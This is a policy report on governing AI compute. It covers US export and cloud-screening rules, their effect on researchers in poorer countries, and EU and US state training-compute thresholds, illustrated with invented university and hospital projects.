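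Egan and Heim argued mainly that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut that customer off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards other suppliers. They wanted the government to require a licence only when a blacklisted company sought a very large amount of computing power.

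Their scheme measures that amount in total FLOP, with a threshold that starts at about the level used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost $50 million by one estimate. Providers would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the full checks. Egan and Heim suggested that "light touch" checks under the 2021 order could apply to everyone below the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than a frontier laboratory or about as much.

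Providers would also check customers above the threshold for "high-risk" features and report matches to the government. Some of these features are specific, such as being on a US blacklist. Others are broad, such as internet addresses in a "country of concern", managers affiliated with research institutions there, and unclear funding. Coming from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, would also count. In August 2023 that list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A research institute in Myanmar that crossed the threshold could therefore be reported because of its location, regardless of how it used the chips.

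In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a wider rule. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment, IP addresses and beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The rule would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts from particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

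Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyber-attacks. That requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order survived, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposed identity checks are therefore not binding, although some providers may have built systems to prepare for them.

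Screening entered export law in January 2026 for one kind of sale. A seller that wants case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 going to China or Macau must certify that the recipient will use procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls for "rigorous" procedures in the explanation it published with the rule. The binding text requires the seller to get a description of the procedures from the recipient and submit it, but sets no standard for judging them. The seller must also name remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.

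These terms could affect poorer countries that rent from Chinese clouds. A university in Pakistan would not be on the list of remote users, because Pakistan is not one of the eight places. But the applicant must also verify that neither the cloud nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this condition means the university would need American permission to publish a model it had fine-tuned on those chips in Shanghai. The same condition could apply to the international AI centres that China has offered developing countries if their computing came from H200s in China.

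Ownership checks may soon become harder. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted organisations to any business they own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. That November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the United States and China also ends.

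If the Affiliates Rule takes effect, it will no longer be enough for providers to compare a customer's name with the lists. Suppose a blacklisted company in Dubai owns 60% of a software firm in Lusaka. The Lusaka firm is on no list, and neither it nor its parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, so a provider could serve it today without noticing a problem. Under the rule, the firm would face the same export restrictions as its owner. Few universities have such an owner, but a small company may have to prove that it doesn't.

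### Counting one customer's computing

To apply a FLOP threshold, a provider has to estimate how much computing each customer has received. It can use the earlier formula for training compute (chips × speed × time × utilisation), applying it to each type of chip and adding the results. Egan and Heim argue that this is easy because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. The bill shows the number and type of chips and the time, but not utilisation or whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider can calculate a maximum more easily than the true figure.

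For the university in Kinshasa, the maximum is 16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000, or about 8.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the researchers used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they performed about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, one-fifth of the maximum. Egan and Heim add that failed runs and experiments can bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. The maximum could therefore be 10 to 20 times the compute used in the final training run.

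The overestimate does no harm at this scale, but it can matter when many people share an account. Suppose a ministry rents 204 H100s for its country's researchers, which is one country's share in the earlier estimate for a $3 billion UN fund. The calculated maximum for a year of continuous use is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the threshold were set at that level, the account would pass the 50% warning in its first year and the threshold after about 19 months, even if no researcher had trained anything larger than a Lingala speech model. Counting each project separately would avoid this, as long as the ministry could show the provider which project used which chips.

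To apply the capacity limit in the November rule, the provider only needs to know how many chips its D:5 customers have at once. It still has to decide whether to count chips that a customer has reserved but left idle, and a careful one will.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors check how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied each customer. They rate this audit as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. An auditor could start by comparing the hours the provider's chips were available with the hours it billed. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If it billed 6 million and could document 1 million of idle time and repairs, 1.76 million would be unexplained, equal to about 200 chips running all year. The auditor would not have to see anyone's data or models, but would learn who the customers were and how much they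 bought, which cloud companies regard as sensitive.

A small provider in Accra might use such an audit to show a bank or a chip exporter that its D:5 customers were far below the limit. The United States has no system for accrediting these auditors. Avellar and Grunewald want one because the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the staff to do the work itself, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would solve the problem. They also describe a less intrusive audit that confirms an exporter checked its customers properly. A provider with good paperwork could pass this audit while underreporting its rentals.

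Neither audit would catch a customer who divides a large job among several clouds. Banks call this problem "structuring". After the United States required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to find such customers, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches and guidance on competition law. But a poor university that combines free credits from three companies would produce the same pattern as someone evading a threshold. A provider should find out where the credits came from before treating the pattern as suspicious.

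### Whom screening shuts out

Egan and Heim expected identity information to be easy to get, since organisations already have it ready for their banks. This is a fair assumption about a company that spends $50 million on a model, but a weaker one about small users in poor countries. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them want to rent AI chips, but some would-be customers have identity papers that a foreign provider can't check online.

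Organisations can have more trouble than individuals proving who they are. In a country at war, the company register may exist only on paper or be years out of date, and the official who could certify a copy may have fled. A volunteer group that builds datasets for African languages may have members in six countries without being a legal entity in any of them. Its members can open personal accounts, but a donor may be unable to give credits to individuals.

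Rich countries can have weak ownership records too. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners, due to begin in January 2024, would make front companies easier to detect. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider that rejects a Congolese start-up because it can't confirm the owners from a register may have the same difficulty with a Delaware company.

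Payment requirements exclude another group. Many cloud providers require an international credit card to open an account, and these cards are uncommon in the poorest countries. A public university may be able to pay only by invoice, after its finance ministry has released foreign currency. Donated credits avoid this problem, but the recipient still has to pass the other checks.

Some customers never reach these checks because the provider has blocked their whole country. Bitdeer, a Singapore bitcoin mining company that now also rents AI chips, restricted access to its AI cloud from internet addresses in all D:5 countries and territories, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). It also tightened its checks on every customer and gave no date for reviewing the restrictions. The company linked the measures to compliance with US export rules,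 although the November rule requires no licence for rentals of less than 12 million TPP to D:5 customers.

An address block also matches the rule poorly. It stops an employee of a London charity who logs in from Juba, even though her employer is headquartered in Britain, but allows the Singapore office of a Chinese company, whose computing counts towards the limit. That may be why Bitdeer combined the block with stricter checks.

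Refusing a country can still make commercial sense. Suppose checking a new customer costs a provider $500, and the provider keeps 20% of what the customer pays. The customer must spend at least $2,500 for the provider to recover the cost of the check. The university in Kinshasa would leave the provider $5,760 after its other costs, so the check would be worthwhile. A student in Bangui who wants 80 hours on one H100 would leave it $40, which is less than the check costs.

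Fear of penalties changes the calculation much more. If the provider thinks a D:5 customer carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $10 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,000. The provider would lose money on both customers, even if the identity check were free. The probability and the fine are assumptions. But large companies often avoid small risks they do not understand, and they have little reason to learn about those risks for a few customers in South Sudan.

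### What happened when banks screened their customers

Banking offers the best evidence of how stricter screening can affect poorer countries. To send money abroad, a bank usually needs a correspondent, a bank elsewhere that holds an account for it and makes payments on its behalf. Correspondents have to check for money laundering and terrorist financing, and can face large fines if they fail. Rice, von Peter and Boar's *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020) found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. The decline was greater where governance and controls on illicit money were weak.

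In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities that replied had seen correspondent relationships decline, and 75% of large international banks reported withdrawing from some. The Caribbean appeared to be the worst-affected region. Banks withdrew partly because of money-laundering rules and partly because some markets earned them too little. These causes are hard to separate because a fixed compliance cost is more likely to make a small customer unprofitable than a large one.

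Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. Their history of the American rules may be a better guide to what cloud companies will do. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did little to enforce reporting, and most banks did not comply. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply across the industry. If the first large penalty under the November rule goes to a cloud provider, others may decide that Bitdeer's approach was sensible.

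The comparison has limits. If a country loses its last correspondent bank, everyone in it has difficulty sending money abroad, but a researcher needs only one willing cloud provider, which can be on another continent. A cloud provider also has less to fear from a mistake, because it can stop the service when it discovers one, while a bank usually can't recall money that has reached a criminal. The November rule also leaves room for small D:5 customers, whereas a bank has to screen even small payments against sanctions lists.

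In other ways cloud customers are more exposed. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a change of policy at two or three of them could remove most of a customer's options. Banks also built their correspondent networks over decades before they started to shrink them, while many of the poorest countries are only beginning to rent AI chips. A provider may never start serving these countries, and nobody would record that as a withdrawal.

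The banking figures also count relationships, not lost payments. Money still reached most places, often by longer and more expensive routes. Researchers in D:5 countries may likewise get computing power through a smaller provider, a foreign colleague's account or a Chinese cloud. A count of refusals would not show how much research they had to give up or how much more they paid.

### Lighter checks for small customers

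Banking regulators responded partly by allowing simpler checks where the risk is low. India lets people without the usual identity documents open "small accounts" with a photograph and a signature, but limits the balance to 50,000 rupees and deposits to 100,000 rupees a year. A cloud provider can enforce a cap on computing use more easily than a bank can enforce these limits, because it controls how many chips a customer can start.

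A light tier for AI chips could cover customers that use up to 32 H100s at once, or chips of equal TPP. Thirty-two H100s fill four standard servers and total about 507,000 TPP, which is 4% of the limit in the November rule. The customer would give a name, an institution if it has one, a verifiable contact address, and a card or donor reference. The provider would run an automatic list check. It would need registration papers and ownership details only above 32 chips. Egan and Heim's full checks would apply at their much higher threshold.

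The table applies these limits to five invented jobs. The FLOP column uses an assumed threshold of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and each chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is the strictest way to count.

| Job | H100s and time | Cost | Share of FLOP threshold | Share of 12 million TPP limit | In the light tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student experiment | 1 for 80 hours | $200 | 0.003% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Lingala speech model | 16 for 30 days | $28,800 | 0.4% | 2% | Yes |
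| Small language model trained from scratch | 64 for 60 days | $230,000 | 3% | 8% | No |
| $1 million of credits used quickly | 758 for 22 days | $1 million | 14% | Just over 100% | No |
| Shared national account | 204 for a year | $4.5 million | 64% | 27% | No |

All five jobs would fall below the FLOP threshold, and all but the shared account would do so by a wide margin. The light tier covers students and fine-tuning, which are probably the most common research uses in countries with little compute. It does not cover a team that trains a model from scratch, but a project with $230,000 to spend can usually provide registration documents. Raising the tier to 64 chips would include that team and still use only 8% of the limit.

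A large customer could get around this screening by opening many small accounts. Twenty-four accounts with 32 H100s each would together exceed the limit in the November rule. A company would need about 165 accounts to match the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia, assuming those chips were B200s. Training a large model across these accounts would be difficult, because training needs fast links between chips and the provider could refuse to connect separate light accounts. Running a finished model is easier to split across accounts, so the provider would have to look for accounts that share a payment source or a pattern of use. It could also cap the total number of chips available to light accounts.

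Lighter paperwork also leaves the combined limit in place, so a data centre with a large Chinese customer may still turn away a student in Bangui. The Bureau of Industry and Security could fix this by not counting D:5 customers that use fewer than 32 H100s toward the limit. Universities and UN agencies can still ask for this change while the bureau is accepting comments on the rule.

Sanctions apply to transactions of any size, so they need a separate solution. The Treasury can issue general licences, which allow a type of transaction without individual applications, and since December 2022 it has used them to protect much of the humanitarian work of charities in sanctioned places. A similar licence for small amounts of research computing could protect providers that had run the required checks in good faith. Without such protection, a provider worried about a $10 million penalty has little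 reason to use the light tier.

A trusted organisation could also check a customer once and vouch for it to several cloud providers. A national research network or a UN agency might do this for universities. Either would know better than a US cloud provider whether a laboratory in Kinshasa exists. But a government that controlled the network could refuse to vouch for researchers it disliked, so applicants would need another way to be verified.

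None of these measures requires a company to accept customers from countries it has decided to avoid. Donors have some influence over this because they choose where to buy credits. They could require a provider to accept every eligible customer whom the law allows it to serve, and to give a reason when it refuses one. Adding this condition to a contract would cost little, although a donor might have to pay slightly more for the credits.

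## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

The limit of 12 million TPP, and many of the checks on cloud customers, depend on who rents the chips and how many they have at once. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead set a threshold for the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Developers whose models exceed it have legal duties, regardless of who owned the chips.

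Suppose a university in Kinshasa rents 800 H100s for a week to run a finished translation model. Its provider is over the US customer limit and needs a licence, but no FLOP threshold applies because the university has not trained anything. Now suppose a Kenyan company trains a language model on 3,300 H100s for 90 days. The company does not count towards the customer limit because Kenya is not in D:5, but its model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the company takes on duties if it offers the model in Europe. The US can stop the university's project by refusing the licence, but none of these FLOP thresholds forbids anyone to train a model. People may confuse the two kinds of rule because some proposals combine them. Egan and Heim, for example, used a FLOP total to decide which cloud customers needed full checks.

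### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. Regulators presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text of July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

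According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Releasing the model as open source does not remove these duties. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, but the duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees.

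A lower threshold matters more for compute pledges. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. A weather model, or a model that only transcribes speech, is outside the category even at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Lingala speech-recognition model would therefore be exempt at any realistic size, but a Lingala chatbot might not be.

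Developers above this lower threshold must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases the model under a genuinely open licence and earns nothing from it needs only the copyright policy and the summary. These may still be difficult for a small team that collected its text from the web without recording every source.

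The Act applies to developers wherever they are based if they make the model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The responsible "provider" is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name. A ministry in Dhaka that paid a contractor to build a national language model and released it in the EU under its own name would be responsible, but the data centre that rented out the chips would not.

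A developer can keep its model out of the EU market by explicitly excluding use there. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if a European company puts a Kenyan model into its product, the Kenyan developer is the provider unless it made such an exclusion. If it did, the European company takes on the provider's duties. This is an easy way to avoid those duties for a team whose users are all in East Africa, but it cuts off European researchers and hospitals that might have used the model.

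The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The American state laws

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

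Any developer of such a model must publish a short report when releasing it, covering matters such as its intended uses and languages. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A "large" developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use of the model, normally every three months.

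Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A start-up that passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have duties under the law but could not be fined for ignoring them. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold. The definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the developer is based, so a foreign company that offers a frontier model in California should assume that the law applies to it.

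New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026. That version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

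The New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a company in Lagos could be covered if it serves customers in Manhattan. The law's exemption for academic research covers accredited universities in New York but not the University of Lagos. A foreign ministry probably falls outside the law, because the law's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

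In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state laws may not last, because a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

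### The abandoned control on model weights

The federal government also had a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold for a while, but it applied to the export of trained models. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The requirement covered every destination because the bureau saw some risk of theft even in allied countries. The bureau also recognised that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers there well.

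The duty to get a licence fell on whoever sent the weights. An American company would have needed one to put such a model on a server in Nairobi, but Kenyans could have used the model over the internet, because users never receive a model's weights. The control did not cover models whose developers had published the weights. It would therefore have affected a poorer country mainly by limiting which models could be hosted there, and perhaps by leaving its users with slower responses from models running on another continent.

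Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the export classification the control relied on. The rules for selling H200s to China contain a separate condition on model weights, which does not depend on FLOP.

### From a cluster to a total

A cluster of 758 H100s is almost exactly at the US customer limit and larger than most single recipients of pledged compute could expect. Each chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is:

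758 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so B200s would do the work in less than half the time the same number of H100s would take. The costs below assume the H100 price of $2.50 an hour.

| Threshold | Cost on H100s | 758 H100s | 758 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> (EU, general-purpose) | $176,000 | 4 days | 1.7 days |
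| 10<sup>25</sup> (EU, systemic risk) | $17.6 million | 386 days | 170 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (California and New York) | $176 million | 10.6 years | 4.6 years |

Newer chips do not get a cluster that has to stay near the customer limit to the thresholds much sooner. It takes only 334 B200s to exceed 12 million TPP, and they need about as long as the 758 H100s to reach each threshold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all these times, because the chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the laws count both the same.

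Compute pledges have almost nothing to do with the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold, but they can exceed the lower EU threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>. The small language model in the earlier table of jobs, which took 64 H100s for 60 days, would use about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A donor's $1 million in cloud credits would buy almost six times as much compute as the lower EU threshold. A university that accepts those credits, trains a language model with them and posts it online for anyone to download should therefore expect to write the copyright policy and the data summary. A donor could pay for that work, which would cost little compared with the credits.

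### Several facilities, one model

Five clusters of 758 H100s training one model together would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 77 days. Splitting the work among countries does not avoid the EU threshold, because Article 51 counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Distant clusters have to exchange results as they train, which slows them down. If that halved their utilisation, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days would take nine clusters.

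Pooling chips could in theory produce much larger totals. The 18,750 H100s that a $3 billion UN fund might buy could together pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 16 days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five months. But every recipient would have to give up its chips for those five months, which is hard to imagine. A shorter joint run is more plausible, for example to train a model for many African languages, although there may be too little text in those languages to justify 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

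The members of such a project should agree beforehand on who will be responsible for the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider under the Commission's guidelines is typically the consortium's coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. A regional computing centre that agreed to handle the administration could therefore be responsible for testing the model and reporting incidents. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so splitting a project among several companies might not keep it below the state's threshold.

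### Fine-tuning a large open model

Most teams with limited compute will adapt a model that someone else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. An open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A team in Dar es Salaam could modify it with up to 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about $3.7 million of H100 time, before becoming a provider. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of Swahili would take 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, one five-thousandth of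 that limit, and cost about $740.

According to Freshfields, when a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the team in Dar es Salaam, the second limit would be about 1/63 of the one based on the model's actual compute, and equal to $59,000 of H100 time. The Swahili project is still far below it, but a longer project might not be, so a team planning one has a reason to choose an open model with published training figures.

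California and New York add the computing power used in original training and later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a team that spends a few hundred dollars adapting someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, although the wording leaves some room for argument.

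Training compute doesn't measure risk very well. A short fine-tuning run can remove the safeguards from an open model, yet it would count as a tiny modification under all three laws.

### Better methods and longer thinking

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over three years. In about five and a half years, the 758 H100s could train an equally capable model in 90 days, and their owner would have no obligations under the California or New York law.

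This helps the owner, but it is a problem for the laws only if a model that was at the frontier five years earlier is still dangerous. For some harms it plainly could be, since instructions for making a pathogen do not become safer when other laboratories build better models. In SB 53, California's legislators conceded that models behind the frontier may later pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state might then need more legislation.

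The thresholds can also change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, which it can do without a new Act. If it lowered the systemic-risk threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the 758 H100s would pass it in 39 days. It could also raise the threshold so that only the newest models are above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the law itself. The present thresholds may not last for the five or ten years that a government expects to use a shared centre.

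A model can also become more capable after training by reasoning longer before it answers, or by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. California counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but none of the laws counts the computation used for reasoning when people run the model.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce a token. At only 10% utilisation, 758 H100s running such a model could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second, enough to work on a thousand hard problems at once. The US customer limit does cover this kind of use.

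### Whether training compute still measures risk

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It keeps the measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give a stronger defence of compute thresholds. They want governments to be able to halt very large training runs, and one of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Their main argument is that a regulator can apply a compute threshold before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of the finished model come later and can find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. This is a good argument for frontier models, which are larger than any seen before, but it is weaker for a small model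 trained by efficient methods, whose likely dangers researchers already know from larger ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will become outdated as methods improve. They suggest running a broad set of tests on new models and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They do not specify which tests to use, and want a large safety margin until testing improves. They also considered memory speed and the speed of links between chips, but thought these too complicated and variable for a first trigger.

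Lawmakers in 2026 have mostly kept the thresholds and attached fairly light duties to them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach in the three states, arguing that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, it matters less that compute is a rough measure, because regulators use the threshold only as a first filter to decide which developers to look at more closely.

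That reply deals well with false alarms, since a developer in the EU whose model is above the threshold but not very capable can say so and ask the Commission to exempt it. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter misses. The EU can partly address this by designating such models, but California and New York have no equivalent power and would have to change their laws to get one.

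The reply also depends on the threshold leading to scrutiny rather than a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a threshold to stop training runs, and they cite existing proposals for an initial ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under that ceiling, the five-cluster project would have to stop on day 77. The American and Chinese companies that had already trained larger models would probably keep them, unless the agreement also covered existing models.

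## Three projects tested against the rules

A compute project has to comply with several rules at once, and a rule that barely affects one project can stop another. These three projects are invented, but their sizes are realistic given the pledges made so far. A university in Malawi buys a cluster of 200 H100s. A group of Indonesian universities builds a regional centre with 1,000 H100s and shares it with researchers from poorer neighbours. A hospital network headquartered in Kinshasa receives $500,000 a year in cloud credits from a donor. As before, an installed H100 costs $40,000, renting one costs $2.50 an hour, and training runs at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

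| | Malawian university | Indonesian regional centre | Congolese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 200 H100s, owned | 1,000 H100s, owned | About 23 H100s, rented all year |
| Cost | $8 million | $40 million | $500,000 a year |
| Total TPP | 3.2 million | 15.8 million | 0.36 million |
| Licence for the destination | No | Yes | No, because the chips stay outside the country |
| Use that counts towards the 12 million TPP limit | Only by users from D:5 countries | Only by users from D:5 countries | All of it |
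| Time to train to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 15 days | 3 days | 4 months |
| Time to train to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4 years | 10 months | 35 years |

### A university cluster in Malawi

Malawi is outside the controlled country groups, so a supplier can send H100s there without a licence. The supplier still has to check the country list on the day of the sale and confirm that the buyer is a university. If its lawyers charge $20,000 for this and the supplier passes on the bill, the cluster costs 0.25% more.

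Ownership causes no difficulty as long as the university buys the chips itself. If a Chinese company installed the cluster and leased it to the university, the company would own the chips and its supplier would need a licence. A Chinese grant for the building would not trigger this requirement.

The cluster is also too small to need a licence for remote access. Even if the university lent every chip to researchers from Zimbabwe, which is in D:5, they would use only 26% of the limit. The university could need a licence if it joined its cluster to a partner's data centre as a single system, because the partner's D:5 customers would then count towards the limit too.

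The European rules could apply sooner than the university expects. The cluster could train a Chichewa language model past 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. To release the model in Europe, the university would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

None of this is likely to stop the project, but the electricity supply might. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster draws 280 kilowatts, or about 2.45 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the grid fails for four hours a day and a diesel generator takes over, power costs about $530,000 a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour from the grid and $2 per litre of diesel. Staff, repairs and an internet connection might add $600,000. Over five years, the university would spend $5.6 million running a cluster that cost $8 million to buy.

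At these prices, owning is cheaper than renting only if researchers keep the chips busy at least 62% of the time. If rental prices fell to an average of $1.75 an hour, that threshold would rise to 89%. A new cluster with few trained users could easily fall short of both. Donors also tend to prefer paying for equipment over diesel, so the university could end up with the $1.1 million annual bill, which worries me much more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules.

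### A regional centre in Indonesia or Brazil

The Indonesian centre cannot install any H100s until its supplier has a licence, because the November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to five more countries, including Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this requirement in section 742.6 of the export regulations. The promise of case-by-case review applies to the limit on remote access in section 744.24, so it doesn't determine how officials will judge the supplier's application.

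Waiting for a licence costs money even if it is granted. If the universities borrowed $15 million at 10% interest for the building and its power connection, each month without chips would cost them $125,000. A nine-month wait would cost $1.1 million, the price of 28 H100s. The Indonesian owners would pay this first and probably recover it later through higher charges to their neighbours. They may not get the loan, since banks increasingly want to see the licence first.

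An American cloud company could fill the same building with chips without a licence, as long as the seller reported the shipment. The centre would probably qualify for this exclusion if the universities brought in an American majority owner. But they would then lose control of the centre, and control may have been their main reason for building it.

A Brazilian centre would need the same licence. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains why Brazil is included. It suggests that the most likely reason is the large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. If the newsletter's inference is right, a university centre in São Paulo would be waiting for a licence because of a commercial project more than 2,000 kilometres away, and Brazil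 will find it harder to get off the list than its lack of known smuggling cases suggests.

The partners could avoid the destination licence by choosing a host outside the controlled groups, such as the Philippines or Paraguay, which has plentiful hydroelectric power. They would then have to find new land, staff and network connections, and the original hosts might withdraw their money.

Once the chips arrive, serving the neighbours is fairly easy. Suppose researchers from Laos, Cambodia and Timor-Leste use 400 chips and universities in Myanmar use 100. Only Myanmar is in D:5, so only its 100 chips count towards the remote-access limit, and they take up 13% of it. A supplier needs a licence to ship one H100 to Vientiane, but Laotian researchers could use all 1,000 chips in Indonesia without any of that use counting towards the limit. The operator has to record where each institution is headquartered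 and cap D:5 use, which is a small job for a centre of this size.

The partners could train a joint model for Southeast Asian languages in 90 days using about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is well above the EU's lower threshold but below its threshold for systemic risk. The partners would need to agree on who would handle the EU paperwork.

### Cloud credits for Congolese hospitals

The hospital network wants to adapt a model that reads chest X-rays and another that transcribes consultations in Lingala. The donor buys credits from a cloud provider with a data centre in Johannesburg. No chips go to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the country's listing in Country Group D:5 does not create a licence requirement based on destination.

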